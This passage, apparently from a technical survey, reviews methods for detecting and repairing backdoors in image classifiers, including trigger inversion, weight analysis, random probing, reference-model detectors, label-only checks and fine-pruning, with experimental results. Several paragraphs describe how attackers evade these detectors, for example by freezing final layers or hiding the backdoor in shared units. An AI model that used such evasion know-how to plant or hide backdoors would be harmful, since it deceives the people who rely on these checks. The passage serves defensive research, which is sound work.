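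Xiang and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifiers were in four groups of 25, and the defender had 100 clean images per class.

| Group of 25 classifiers | Pairwise detector | Neural Cleanse, default | Neural Cleanse, best L2 variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four altered pixels, one source class: detected | 92% | 36% | 56% |
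| Chessboard, one source class: detected | 92% | 16% | 64% |
| Chessboard, nine source classes: detected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No backdoor: correctly passed | 100% | 84% | 72% |

The pairwise detector had to identify a correct source class as well as the target class, while Neural Cleanse only had to identify the target. In its two failures in the second row, the pairwise detector found the backdoor and the right target class, but picked a source class that the attacker hadn't chosen. The trigger also strongly affected that class.

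No false alarms in 25 clean models is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. The comparison also somewhat favours the newer method, because Wang and colleagues developed and tested theirs on visible patches, and none of these triggers was a visible patch. Yang and colleagues later ran both detectors on classifiers whose trigger was a 3×3-pixel patch that worked on images from every class. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in 90% of trials, and the pairwise detector found it in none.

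Each method is therefore good at finding the kind of trigger it assumes. A more general version of Xiang and colleagues' method looks for a small change to the output of the network's first layer instead of to the pixels. It found between 88% and 100% of the backdoors in the three groups above, with no false alarms. It also detected a chessboard pattern that multiplied pixel values by 1.02 instead of adding to them, and a pasted patch that the original version missed. Alternatively, a user who knows nothing about the trigger can run several detectors, but this produces more false alarms. Two independent tests that each wrongly flag 5% of clean models will together flag almost 10%.

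### Triggers that are visible objects

A tennis ball or a pair of sunglasses is a large change to an image by any measure, often larger than the change needed to move images between two classes not involved in the attack, so looking for an unusually small change won't reveal it. In their paper on visible triggers, Xiang and colleagues instead fix the area that the pattern may cover and measure how many images it can move to another class.

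They rely on two properties of such backdoors. First, a network trained with the object in various places responds to it anywhere, as the butterfly experiment in the first section showed, so the user can search in any part of the picture. Second, a degraded copy of the object usually still works, so a small area is often enough to hold a working piece of the trigger. A butterfly buried in heavy random noise still made the network label 88% of deer as "horse", and a tennis ball cropped to 36% of its size turned 62% of chihuahuas into "Abyssinian". The second property is less dependable, since sunglasses cropped to the same degree worked on only 27% of faces.

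For each pair of classes, the user places a square of width $w$ in a fixed position, such as the top left corner, and searches for the contents that maximise the network's average probability for class $t$. The share of class $s$ images that move to $t$ with the best contents is the maximum achievable misclassification fraction, $\rho_{stw}$. The user repeats this for $L$ different widths and averages:

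$$\bar\rho_{st} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{w}\rho_{stw}$$

If the largest average over all pairs exceeds a threshold, the user concludes that there is a backdoor. The squares in the experiments ranged from 8% to 22% of the image's width, or three to seven pixels for a picture 32 pixels wide. They must be smaller than the objects the classifier is meant to recognise. In a bigger square, the search could draw a small horse in the corner of a deer photograph, and even a clean classifier would then appear to have a backdoor.

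The researchers tested this on nine attacks, using five datasets and five network designs, with one backdoored and one clean network per attack. The triggers included a rainbow, bullet holes and a marmot. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated all nine backdoored networks from the clean ones, and the pair with the highest average was always the attacker's. Three further attacks, which used every other class as a source, were also easy to detect. Neural Cleanse detected two of the original nine, even though the researchers tuned $\lambda$ in its favour for each attack. They gave it fewer clean images than their own detector in seven of the nine cases, but the bigger handicap was probably that each attack had only one source class.

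Nine clean networks are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. The threshold is also harder to justify than the pairwise detector's 0.05, because the researchers chose the range of 0.6 to 0.8 after seeing the results, and a user with a different kind of image would have no such results to base a choice on. An attacker could also train the trigger in one fixed position, which breaks the first property and might defeat a search in the wrong corner. But such a trigger works reliably only in that position, so it would be of little use on a physical object in front of a camera.

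### Innocent classes that look like backdoors

All these detectors are based on the assumption that, without a hidden trigger, it takes a large change to the inputs to make a classifier mistake one class for another, but some pairs of classes are easy to confuse. If a classifier already mistakes a tenth of cats for dogs, a small change is enough to make it mistake the rest, so the search will find a small change for that pair whether or not anyone has tampered with the model.

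Xiang and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by giving each pair a handicap. As the search runs, it produces a series of points that show the size of the change and the share of images moved so far. For an easily confused pair the series starts above zero, because some images are already in the wrong class before the search has changed anything. The correction fits a smooth curve (a cubic polynomial) through the points and extends it backwards to where the share would have been zero. The extra distance, $d^{(0)}_{st}$, is an estimate of how large a change the existing confusion is worth, and the corrected reciprocal is

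$$r^{c}_{st} = \frac{1}{d(v_{st}) + d^{(0)}_{st}}$$

On the classifiers with four altered pixels, this correction raised detection from 92% to 96%. At a stricter alarm threshold of 0.01, it raised detection from 84% to 96%, presumably because confused but innocent pairs no longer stretched the fitted curve. The correction was mainly meant to reduce false alarms, but the experiment couldn't show whether it does, because there were no false alarms without it. The correction also doesn't help when two classes look alike but the classifier still tells them apart. The researchers concede that such a pair may need as small a change as a real backdoor, and with no initial confusion the handicap is zero.

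#### Removing a class's own features from the search

Yang and colleagues took up a broader form of the problem in December 2025. A class may have such strong features of its own that adding a small amount of them to images from other classes makes the model assign those images to that class. This produces a false alarm in a clean model and can hide the backdoor in a backdoored one, because the true target class no longer stands out.

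Class subspace orthogonalization addresses this problem by preventing the search from using a class's own features. Those features are the only way to get the model to assign other images to a non-target class, but the trigger also works for the target class. With a class's own features excluded, the search should fail for the non-target classes and still partly succeed for the target class.

For a simple linear classifier they can show this exactly. Such a classifier gives an input $y$ the score $w_k^\top y$ for class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. For common training methods, the weights of an innocent class are a weighted sum of its own training examples, and those of the target class contain an extra term for an example $b$ with the trigger:

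$$w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i^{(k)} y_i^{(k)} \quad (k\neq t), \qquad w_t = \sum_i \gamma_i^{(t)} y_i^{(t)} + \alpha b$$

Suppose the search for the length-1 input with the highest score for class $k$ is restricted to inputs at right angles to all the training examples of that class. For a class that isn't the target, every term in the sum is then zero, so the highest score is zero too. For the target class, the part of $\alpha b$ at right angles to the clean examples remains, and the highest score is the length of that part. The backdoor therefore stands out however strong the other classes' features are.

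The practical version is an approximation, because a deep network doesn't obey this formula and the user doesn't have the training examples. It uses about ten clean images per class to learn which outputs of the network's last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that pick out visual features) the classifier relies on to recognise that class. It then adds a penalty to the detector's search whenever the candidate pattern produces similar outputs. The rest of the detector stays the same, so the penalty can be added to many existing methods. Yang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse, the pairwise detector and MMBD, whose original form needs no clean samples.

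To make the test hard, they used the fewest doctored training images that still gave a working backdoor. For each attack they trained ten backdoored classifiers and ran every detector five times on each, and did the same with ten clean ones. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, with each detector's original score first and its score with the penalty second.

| Detector | Clean models passed | Patch, all source classes | Chessboard, one source class | Chessboard, mixed labels | Coarsened colours, one source class |
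|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% → 70% | 90% → 100% | 70% → 82% | 42% → 54% | 0% → 8% |
| Pairwise detector | 62% → 72% | 0% → 54% | 100% → 100% | 90% → 100% | 0% → 12% |
| MMBD | 86% → 96% | 82% → 92% | 32% → 78% | 0% → 66% | 0% → 36% |

Yang and colleagues devised the "mixed labels" attack for the test. The attacker also puts the trigger on some images from classes outside the attack and labels those correctly, which trains the network to respond to the trigger only in the source class. With the chessboard trigger, this cut the share of other images that the trigger misdirected from 58% to 24%. The backdoor then has fewer side effects to detect, and most detectors did worse.

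The penalty helped in nearly every case, often by a large margin, but the results for clean models are less reassuring. Without the penalty, the pairwise detector wrongly flagged 38% of clean classifiers, compared with none of 25 in the 2020 experiments. Both tests used CIFAR-10 and 100 clean images per class, though with different networks. The penalty lowered this only to 28%, so a user who relied on this detector would discard more than one in four good models. The penalty did not reduce Neural Cleanse's false alarms. MMBD with the penalty did best, with false alarm rates of 4% on CIFAR-10, 14% on the German traffic signs and 12% on a 40-class set of everyday objects. These percentages are rough because they come from only ten clean models per dataset.

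MMBD with the penalty needs fairly few clean images. With five per class, it detected a simple patch attack 96% of the time, and 90% of the time when 30% of the images had the wrong label. Blurring the images or changing their colours made little difference. This tolerance matters to the owner of an old system, whose archive may be poorly labelled or come from a different camera. With only one image per class, however, the false alarm rate rose to 30%.

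An attacker who knows about the method could build the trigger out of the target class's own features. Yang and colleagues tried this with random pieces of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target, and still detected at least 90% of the backdoors, even when the dog was plainly visible in the doctored pictures. The method did worse against other attacks. Tripling the number of correctly labelled trigger images in a mixed-label attack with a patch reduced detection from 70% to 46%. Against an attack that trains the network to process doctored and clean images alike inside its layers, the penalty raised detection from 0% to only 40%. That attack requires control over the training, which a dishonest firm hired to train the model would have.

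### The cost of searching many classes

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes.

| Classes | Searches, one per pair | Searches, one per target class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 43 | 1,806 | 43 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000 |

The Neural Cleanse column on the right makes the saving look larger than it is. Each Neural Cleanse search uses images from all the other classes at once, so with $N$ clean images per class and $T$ steps per search, both methods need about $2NTK(K-1)$ passes through the network. In practice the pairwise detector was a little faster, at 698 seconds per ten-class model against 912, because finding one pattern that moves nine classes takes more steps than finding one that moves a single class.

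At under eight seconds a pair, 100 classes would take about 21 hours on the same machine, and 1,000 classes about three months. The 100-class estimate is probably too low. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) report in *L-RED* that the pairwise detector needed several days for a model trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Because the searches are independent, an organisation with many processors can run them in parallel.

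L-RED saves time by using fewer clean images. Like Neural Cleanse it runs one search per target class with images from all the others, so even one or two per class add up to a reasonable number. Unlike Neural Cleanse, it doesn't assume that the trigger works on all of them. Each source class has a weight $w_s$, and the search looks for the smallest change that meets the target fraction on the weighted average,

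$$Q_t = \sum_{s\neq t} w_s\, q_{st} \ge \pi$$

where $q_{st}$ is the share of class $s$ images that have moved to $t$. The weights start out equal. After each step, the method makes $w_s$ proportional to $\exp(q_{st}/T)$, where $T$ is now a "temperature" equal to $-\log Q_t$. Early on, few images have moved, $T$ is high and the weights stay nearly equal. As the pattern begins to work, $T$ falls and the weight shifts to the classes that are giving way, which in a backdoored model should be the attacker's source classes. Shifting it all at once would risk settling on the wrong class because of a small early lead.

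The researchers tested L-RED on 60 CIFAR-10 classifiers whose backdoors had invisible triggers and one, three or nine source classes, and on ten clean classifiers. With eight clean images per class, L-RED detected all 60 backdoors and flagged none of the clean models. With the same images, the pairwise detector found 29 backdoors, wrongly flagged three clean models and took about as long. With two images per class, L-RED needed only about two and a half minutes per model, detected 56 backdoors and wrongly flagged one clean model.

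On CIFAR-100, the method finished in under three hours using one clean image per class, and correctly distinguished one backdoored model from one clean model.

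## Checking with the weights alone or with queries alone

L-RED can work with one clean image per class, but some users have none. *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mentions classifiers for rare diseases, whose images are scarce and private, and websites that distribute models that strangers upload without any test data. In both cases, the user has only the weights. Other users can't see the weights, because the classifier runs on the supplier's server and returns only its answers.

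### Starting the search from random noise

Trigger inversion looks for a pattern to add to clean images. MM-BD, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, introduced, does without the images. (It is the MMBD of the previous section's table.) It uses the scores that a network computes for the classes just before converting them into probabilities. If $g_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for input $x$, the method looks for the input that puts class $c$ furthest ahead of its nearest rival:

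$$r_c = \max_x\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

The search for a class's maximum margin starts from 30 images of random noise, follows the gradient uphill from each, and keeps the largest margin found. The input may look like anything, as long as each pixel stays within its permitted range. Repeating the search for every class of a ten-class model gives ten maximum margins.

The target class should have an unusually large one. Photographs of trucks differ from each other in many ways, while the trigger is the same in every doctored photograph, so the network overlearns it. A linear classifier with scores $w_c^\top x$ shows the effect. Suppose that training has given every training example a margin of at least $\tau$, and that $x_s$ is a clean image from the source class and $x_s+v$ the same image with the trigger, labelled $t$. Then

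$$(w_s-w_t)^\top x_s \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad (w_t-w_s)^\top (x_s+v)\ge\tau$$

and adding the two gives $(w_t-w_s)^\top v \ge 2\tau$. The trigger by itself favours the target class over the source class by at least twice the margin that training guarantees for an ordinary picture. This compares two minimums, so it doesn't prove that the target class will have the largest margin of all, and a deep network isn't linear anyway. The real support for the method is experimental.

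To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD sets it aside, fits a Gamma distribution $H$ to the other $K-1$, and computes

$$p = 1-H(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The test raises an alarm if $p$ is below 0.05. With ten classes, the largest margin must then exceed the 99.4th percentile of the fitted curve. That percentile is hard to estimate reliably because the curve is fitted to only nine numbers.

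Wang and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets. Depending on the attack, it detected 73–100% of the backdoors and identified the target class correctly. It wrongly flagged seven of 100 clean models. On CIFAR-10, it detected slightly fewer backdoors with one source class (77–90%) than with nine (90–100%). Checking a model took 27 seconds for ten classes and about eight minutes for 200.

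The signal depends on how thoroughly the network has learned the trigger. In one series of attacks, the detector caught one model in ten when the trigger worked on 11% of images, and every model when it worked on 94%. Missing a backdoor that works only 11% of the time does the defender little harm. The tests in the previous section are more worrying, because the attacker used as few doctored images as possible and MM-BD in its original form missed every mixed-label chessboard. The researchers also acknowledge that a training set with far more examples of one class than of the others may cause similar overfitting, so an honest supplier's model could set off the alarm.

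### Starting the search in the middle of the network

The early layers of a network turn a picture into a list of features, and the later layers choose a class from that list. FreeEagle cuts the network between the two (at the eighth layer of a common 16-layer design) and examines only the later part.

1. For each class, compute an artificial list of features that the later layers confidently assign to that class.
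2. Feed each list through the later layers and record the probability of every other class.
3. For each class $k$, average the probabilities that it received from the lists made for the other classes. Call this $v_k$.
4. Measure how far the largest average stands out from the rest, using the first and third quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ of the averages:

$$M=\frac{\max_k v_k - Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

For a backdoor to work, training must make the trigger's features override those of the source class in the later layers. Fu and colleagues argue that this gives the target class slightly too much probability even when the trigger is absent, perhaps 0.01 where another wrong class would get 0.00001. The method tests each class as a possible source, so it can also detect backdoors that affect only some classes.

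Similar classes complicate this. In an untampered CIFAR-10 model, the "dog" features gave some probability to "cat", and $M$ was 0.96. One backdoored model scored 3.68, as expected, but another scored only 0.40 because its target class and "cat" both had high values, so neither stood out. The researchers therefore measure the distance of $M$ from a typical clean value, which they set at 1.0 for colour pictures. The clean model then scores 0.04, and the backdoored models score 2.68 and 0.60. This fix is slightly awkward because it requires knowing what a typical clean value is.

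Across all attacks and datasets, FreeEagle found 65% of backdoors and wrongly flagged 4% of clean models. Neural Cleanse, which had access to clean images, found 28% at a similar false alarm rate. FreeEagle did best with a small patch that works on every class (97–99%) and less well with triggers limited to certain source classes (70–89%). One attack used a natural scene as its trigger, making the classifier misread sheep only when they stood in a meadow. FreeEagle found 62% of these backdoors. Checking a model took between 18 seconds and 18 minutes. The quartiles mean little when there are only a few classes, so the method suits a 43-class sign classifier better than one that sorts parts into sound and faulty.

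FreeEagle needs no clean images, but the researchers chose its alarm threshold from the scores of models they knew to be clean or backdoored. A user with a single model would have to use that threshold without knowing whether it fits.

### Feeding random numbers to the last layers

HTell, from Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, does no searching at all. It generates lists of random numbers in the form that the network's final layers expect, feeds them in, and averages the probability that each class receives:

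$$\bar p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_{n,i}$$

The idea is that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the network assigns to the target class, so more of the random lists fall in it. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell reports a backdoor and identifies that class as its target. In one test, on a ten-class digit reader, the threshold was 0.179, compared with the 0.1 that each class would have received if the answers were spread evenly.

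The random numbers have to suit the architecture (the design of the network's layers). If the features are never negative, HTell draws the numbers evenly between 0 and 1. If the features can have either sign, it mostly draws them from a bell curve around zero. On one architecture, the wrong choice cut detection from 97% to 63%. For one design, the researchers also replaced the average with a measure that gives more weight to a few very strong responses.

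In the main test, HTell found 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged nine of 426 clean ones. A check took about 13 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. At that speed, a repository could scan every model it receives.

An attacker who knows about HTell can easily defeat it by training a clean classifier, freezing its final layers, and training the backdoor into the earlier ones. When Yu and colleagues tried this, detection fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs, while the classifiers lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. Feeding the random numbers in one block earlier brought detection back to about 90%. The attacker could presumably freeze that block too, but freezing too many layers may weaken the backdoor. When Fu and colleagues confined a backdoor to the layers before the tenth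 in a traffic-sign classifier, the trigger worked on only about 5% of images.

Backdoors with several target classes need a different version of the test, because no single class stands out. That version compares all of the suspect model's averages with those typical of clean models, so the user needs clean models too.

### Reading the weights directly

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights, without running any input through the network. The last layer is the natural place to start. It gives class $i$ the score $w_i^\top f+b_i$, where $f$ is the list of features, $w_i$ the weights for that class and $b_i$ a fixed bonus called the bias. When training shows the network a doctored image labelled $t$, the gradients of the loss are

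$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=(p_t-1)f,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_t}=p_t-1$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the network currently gives to $t$. Since $p_t$ is below 1, each training step adds a little of $f$ to $w_t$ and raises $b_t$. Genuine pictures of the target class have this effect too, but the doctored ones all push in the direction of the trigger's features.

An early detector therefore just looked for the class with the highest average weight. This works on some architectures but not others. In one test in the HTell paper, it found every patch-trigger backdoor in GoogLeNet models and none in PreactResNet18 models. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* that this happens because some backdoored models have larger weights for the target class, while others have a larger bias or only an unusual spread of weights.

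Their own detector, DFBScanner, starts with 62 statistics of the last layer, including averages, variances, lengths and biases. It keeps those that best separate a reference set of models already known to be clean or backdoored, and combines them into one score per class. It then compares the suspect's list of scores, $s$, with the average list from the clean reference models, $\bar s$. The alarm goes off if the two point in sufficiently different directions:

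$$\frac{s\cdot\bar s}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert\bar s\rVert}<\lambda$$

The class with the highest score is the suspected target. (The independent tests run for TrojAI, which come later, also included weight analysis.)

The table shows these results alongside those from the HTell paper, which retested the two older methods on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. Where a cell has two percentages, the first is the share of backdoors found and the second is the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

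| Method | Result in its own paper | Time per model | Retest in the HTell paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-BD | 73–100%, by attack; 7% | 27 to 503 seconds | 35%; 19% |
| FreeEagle | 65%; 4% | 18 to 1,058 seconds | 35%; 13% |
| HTell | 99%; 2% | 0.013 seconds | – |
| DFBScanner | 97%; 4% | 0.001 seconds | – |

The abstract of the DFBScanner paper gives a false alarm rate of 0.95%, but that figure comes from a smaller trial, in which DFBScanner wrongly flagged two of 210 clean models. In the full trial, it wrongly flagged 16 of 382, or about 4.2%.

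MM-BD does far worse in the retest. The researchers who ran it have a rival method, so they are not ideal judges, but they adjusted MM-BD's threshold for each combination of dataset and architecture, which should have helped it. The original experiments used only one architecture per dataset, and a separate group has since found that MM-BD separates clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 models well on one architecture and no better than guessing on another. The newest methods may also do worse when other researchers test them. HTell and DFBScanner come from overlapping teams and were tested on similar collections of models, so their high scores don't confirm each other.

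### Learning from known clean and backdoored models

HTell needs 570 reference models to set up, and DFBScanner needs 1,024. Other detectors learn the whole test from such models. Kolouri and colleagues' universal litmus patterns are the simplest example. The developer trains many clean and many backdoored networks, shows them all the same few patterns, and passes their answers to a small program that guesses which networks have a backdoor. Training adjusts the patterns and the program together until the guesses are good. The user then shows the finished patterns to the suspect network and reads off one score. The user needs no clean images or weights, so the method also works on a classifier behind a server, provided that the server returns probabilities.

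Detectors that learn from reference models have difficulty with architectures that were not in the reference set. In *ARCGEN*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on three architectures and tested them on those and three others. The table gives the results for a patch trigger on German traffic signs as ROC-AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation of clean and backdoored models. MNTD is an older detector that also learns from reference models, while MM-BD uses none.

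| Architecture tested | Litmus patterns | MNTD | ArcGen | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (in the reference set) | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MobileNetV2 (new) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| ShuffleNetV2 (new) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| EfficientNetB0 (new) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Models with different architectures give different answers to the same pattern even when neither has a backdoor, so a detector can wrongly flag a clean model whose architecture it wasn't trained on. ArcGen tries to remove these differences by passing the answers through extra layers before judging them. It trains a second network to predict the architecture from the layers' output, and trains the layers to make that prediction fail while keeping the information that reveals a backdoor. It also trains the layers to give similar results for models with the same backdoor but different architectures.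 Without the extra layers, ArcGen's average score on traffic signs fell from 0.87 to 0.54.

This is a real improvement, though a score of 0.62 on EfficientNetB0 is of little use. The detector also has to be trained for roughly the same task as the classifier. When Yang and colleagues trained it on ten classes of everyday pictures and tested it on models for ten different classes, the overall score for the patch trigger was 0.76.

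A user rarely has a set of reference models. ArcGen's traffic-sign test used 1,536 of them, trained using 45% of the original training set. Anyone with those resources would have little need for the supplier's classifier, and Wang and colleagues point out that a user with even one clean model for the same task could use that instead. They also found that MNTD took 32 hours to prepare and run on CIFAR-10, while MM-BD took 27 seconds.

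Downloading reference models saves the user from training them, but some of the downloads may have backdoors, and there may be none for an unusual task. The backdoored half of the set is even harder to get, because it should contain something like the attack the user fears, and the user doesn't know what that attack is.

An app store or a model repository is in a better position, because it can build one reference set and use it on thousands of models. It might not need to know which of its models are clean. Yu and colleagues mixed clean and backdoored models and used HTell to rank them by suspicion, without setting a threshold. The backdoored models ranked near the top, even when they made up half of the mix. A repository could then check the top-ranked models more slowly and carefully.

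### What an acceptance test can tell a user who only has queries

A user without the weights will probably begin by sending ordinary inputs and counting the mistakes. Suppose that the classifier gets 10,000 in a row right. If its true error rate on such inputs were $e$, the chance of this would be $(1-e)^{10{,}000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$e = 1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.0003$$

so the user can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.03%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of inputs.) The bound holds if the inputs are a random sample of the ones that the classifier will meet in ordinary use, and if their labels are right. Few image classifiers would pass so strict a test, and a user who sees some mistakes will get a looser bound from the same kind of reasoning.

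The bound doesn't cover inputs with a trigger, since the test normally contains none. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker decides how often the trigger appears and may need only one well-chosen input.

A longer test hardly helps. If a trigger appears by chance in one picture out of 100,000, a test with 10,000 pictures has a 9.5% chance of including it, and a sensible attacker will choose a much rarer trigger. A backdoored model and an untampered one with the same clean accuracy are equally likely to pass, so a user should be as suspicious after the test as before.

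### Finding a backdoor from labels alone

AEVA, which Junfeng Guo, Ang Li and Cong Liu published in 2022, is a detector for users who see only the label that the classifier chooses. Like trigger inversion, it tries to push clean images into another class. Without the weights it can't compute the gradient, so it estimates one by trial and error. In the basic form of this technique, the user takes an image $x$ near the boundary of class $t$, adds many small random patterns $u_b$, and notes which ones lead to the answer $t$:

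$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

Here $\phi$ is $+1$ if the classifier answers $t$ and $-1$ if it doesn't, and $\delta$ sets the size of the patterns. The average points roughly in the direction that makes $t$ more likely. In an untampered model, the change needed to reach a class tends to be spread over many pixels. If a small patch triggers a backdoor, the change that leads to the target class is concentrated in a few pixels, where it forms a peak. AEVA measures the height of the peak for each class and flags the model if one class has a much higher peak than the others. A trigger spread thinly over the whole picture, such as the chessboard, should produce no such peak, so AEVA would miss it.

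Checking with queries alone can take a very large number of them. Suppose each estimate takes 100 queries, moving one image takes 50 estimates, and the user moves 20 images towards each of ten classes. The check then takes a million queries, or more than a day at ten per second. A host may charge for the queries, limit them, or block an account that sends so many nearly identical pictures. A dishonest host could also recognise the test and answer from a clean model.

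*Model X-ray*, the label-only method from the first section, instead examines how the classifier divides the space between clean images. ArcGen avoids the long search by using patterns prepared in advance, but it needs probabilities instead of labels, and preparing the patterns requires reference models. A user of a hosted classifier therefore needs either a great many queries or a great many reference models.

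### Asking whether a particular record was in the training set

In membership inference, the user already holds a record, such as a photograph with its label, and tests whether the supplier trained on it. Networks tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so a simple test is to compute the loss on the record, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, and infer that the record was used in training if the loss is unusually low.

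But some pictures are easy, and any decent classifier will be confident about them. Better tests account for this by training more networks, some with the record and some without, and checking which group the supplier's model resembles more. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced these imitation models in 2017. Like the reference sets above, they take data and computing power to build.

The test can be useful when the user has a specific suspicion. If somebody has shown that a public collection contains doctored images, a user could check whether the supplier's model was trained on them. Photographers could also use it to look for evidence that a supplier had trained on their pictures.

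A membership test can't replace an audit, because the user has to supply the records to be tested. Recovering memorised text from a model doesn't require candidate records, but it mainly concerns language models. The user can't try every possible picture, since there are more than $10^{7000}$ different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Even a long list of plausible candidates can produce many false positives. Suppose that ten of 10,000 candidates were in the training set, and that the test recognises half of the true members and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. It will return about five true members and 100 false ones.

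Someone who has a suspected doctored image with a visible trigger can copy the trigger onto other pictures, send those to the classifier and see whether the answers change. This is usually more useful than checking whether the image was in the training set, because it tests for the backdoor itself.

Some backdoors don't come from altered training data. One attack in the HTell tests used no training data and changed the weights of a finished classifier directly, in about 11 milliseconds. A complete and accurate list of the model's training examples would not reveal this backdoor.

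## Repairing the model or filtering its inputs

One advantage of replacing a suspect classifier, as Xiang and colleagues advise, is that the user doesn't have to work out whether a repair succeeded. After a repair, the user can easily measure clean accuracy, but can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger, which they know only approximately or not at all. The researchers in this section could measure it because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

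An owner cannot discard a model if nobody else can supply a replacement. The vendor of an old fault classifier may have closed, and no other firm may have collected pictures of those faults. If there are other suppliers, they may have started from the same public model and passed on the same backdoor. Even when a good replacement is available, it may take months to install, and the old classifier has to stay in use until then.

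Some of the detectors described earlier also flag more than a quarter of clean models, so discarding every flagged model would waste good ones. Repairing flagged models is a better option if it does little harm to the clean ones. When Wang and colleagues repaired classes that Neural Cleanse had wrongly flagged in two face recognisers, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the classifier on clean samples, in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain why this often fails. A network consists of units, or neurons, and a typical unit computes

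$$a=\max(0,\;w^\top h+b)$$

where $h$ is the output of the previous layer, and $w$ and $b$ are the unit's own weights and bias. If $w^\top h+b$ is negative for every clean image, the unit outputs zero for all of them, and a tiny change to $w$ or $b$ makes no difference. The gradient is therefore zero, and fine-tuning leaves the unit as it was. Gu and colleagues had found that backdoors tend to use units of this kind, which are idle on clean images and respond only to the trigger.

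The user can remove the idle units, which is called pruning. The user runs clean samples through the network, records each unit's average output, and removes units one at a time, starting with the least active. Liu and colleagues did this in the last convolutional layer. Removing the first units affected neither clean accuracy nor the backdoor. Later removals disabled the backdoor while clean accuracy stayed about the same, and accuracy started to fall only after that. The backdoor failed once 68–82% of the layer's units were gone. A user can't tell when this happens, so Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when clean accuracy had dropped by 4%. By then the attack success rate was 0% for a face recogniser, 13% for a speech recogniser and 35% for a traffic-sign reader.

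However, a backdoor doesn't have to be in separate units, as Liu and colleagues showed by building an attack. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes the idle units, trains the backdoor into the units that remain, and then puts the idle ones back with lowered biases so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes this network first removes the idle units, which don't contain the backdoor. In the face recogniser, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

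Fine-pruning combines the two repairs by pruning the model first and then fine-tuning it. If the backdoor has its own units, pruning removes them. If it shares units with ordinary behaviour, those units are active on clean images, so fine-tuning can change them. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then the attack success rate.

| Classifier and attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
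|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary backdoor | 97.8%; 100% | 97.8%; 0% | 97.8%; 0% |
| Faces, backdoor in shared units | 97.4%; 99.8% | 97.8%; 0% | 97.7%; 0% |
| Speech, ordinary backdoor | 99.0%; 77.0% | 99.0%; 43.5% | 98.8%; 2.0% |
| Speech, backdoor in shared units | 98.8%; 78.0% | 98.8%; 52.0% | 98.6%; 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | 84.9%; 99.1% | 85.7%; 92.1% | 87.3%; 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, backdoor in shared units | 82.0%; 89.9% | 87.2%; 41.9% | 87.4%; 36.6% |

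Any misreading counts as a success for the traffic-sign attack, which makes it harder to stop. Still, a sign reader that a sticker can fool more than a quarter of the time is not safe to put back in a car.

A user can apply fine-pruning without knowing the trigger or having detected a backdoor, so it suits someone whose checks were inconclusive. It does require clean samples, such as data that a customer kept back when outsourcing the training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their networks in a few minutes on powerful processors, while training one of the same designs from scratch can take days. They don't guarantee that the method works, since an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning never removes the backdoor. Adding random noise to the weights first would make this harder. Enough noise would certainly remove the backdoor, but the user would then be training a new network.

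### Unlearning a recovered trigger

A user who has recovered a trigger by inversion can train the network to give the right answer whether or not the trigger is present. Wang and colleagues took clean images, added the recovered trigger to 20% of them, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the network for a single pass through this set. The table uses the same order as before, and its last column shows the results of fine-tuning on clean images alone.

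| Classifier | Before | Unlearning | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5%; 99.9% | 97.7%; 0.6% | 97.4%; 93.4% |
| German traffic signs | 96.5%; 97.4% | 92.9%; 0.1% | 92.0%; 95.7% |
| YouTube faces | 97.5%; 97.2% | 97.9%; 6.7% | 97.8%; 95.1% |
| Faces, trigger tuned to chosen units | 70.8%; 99.9% | 79.2%; 3.7% | 79.5%; 10.9% |

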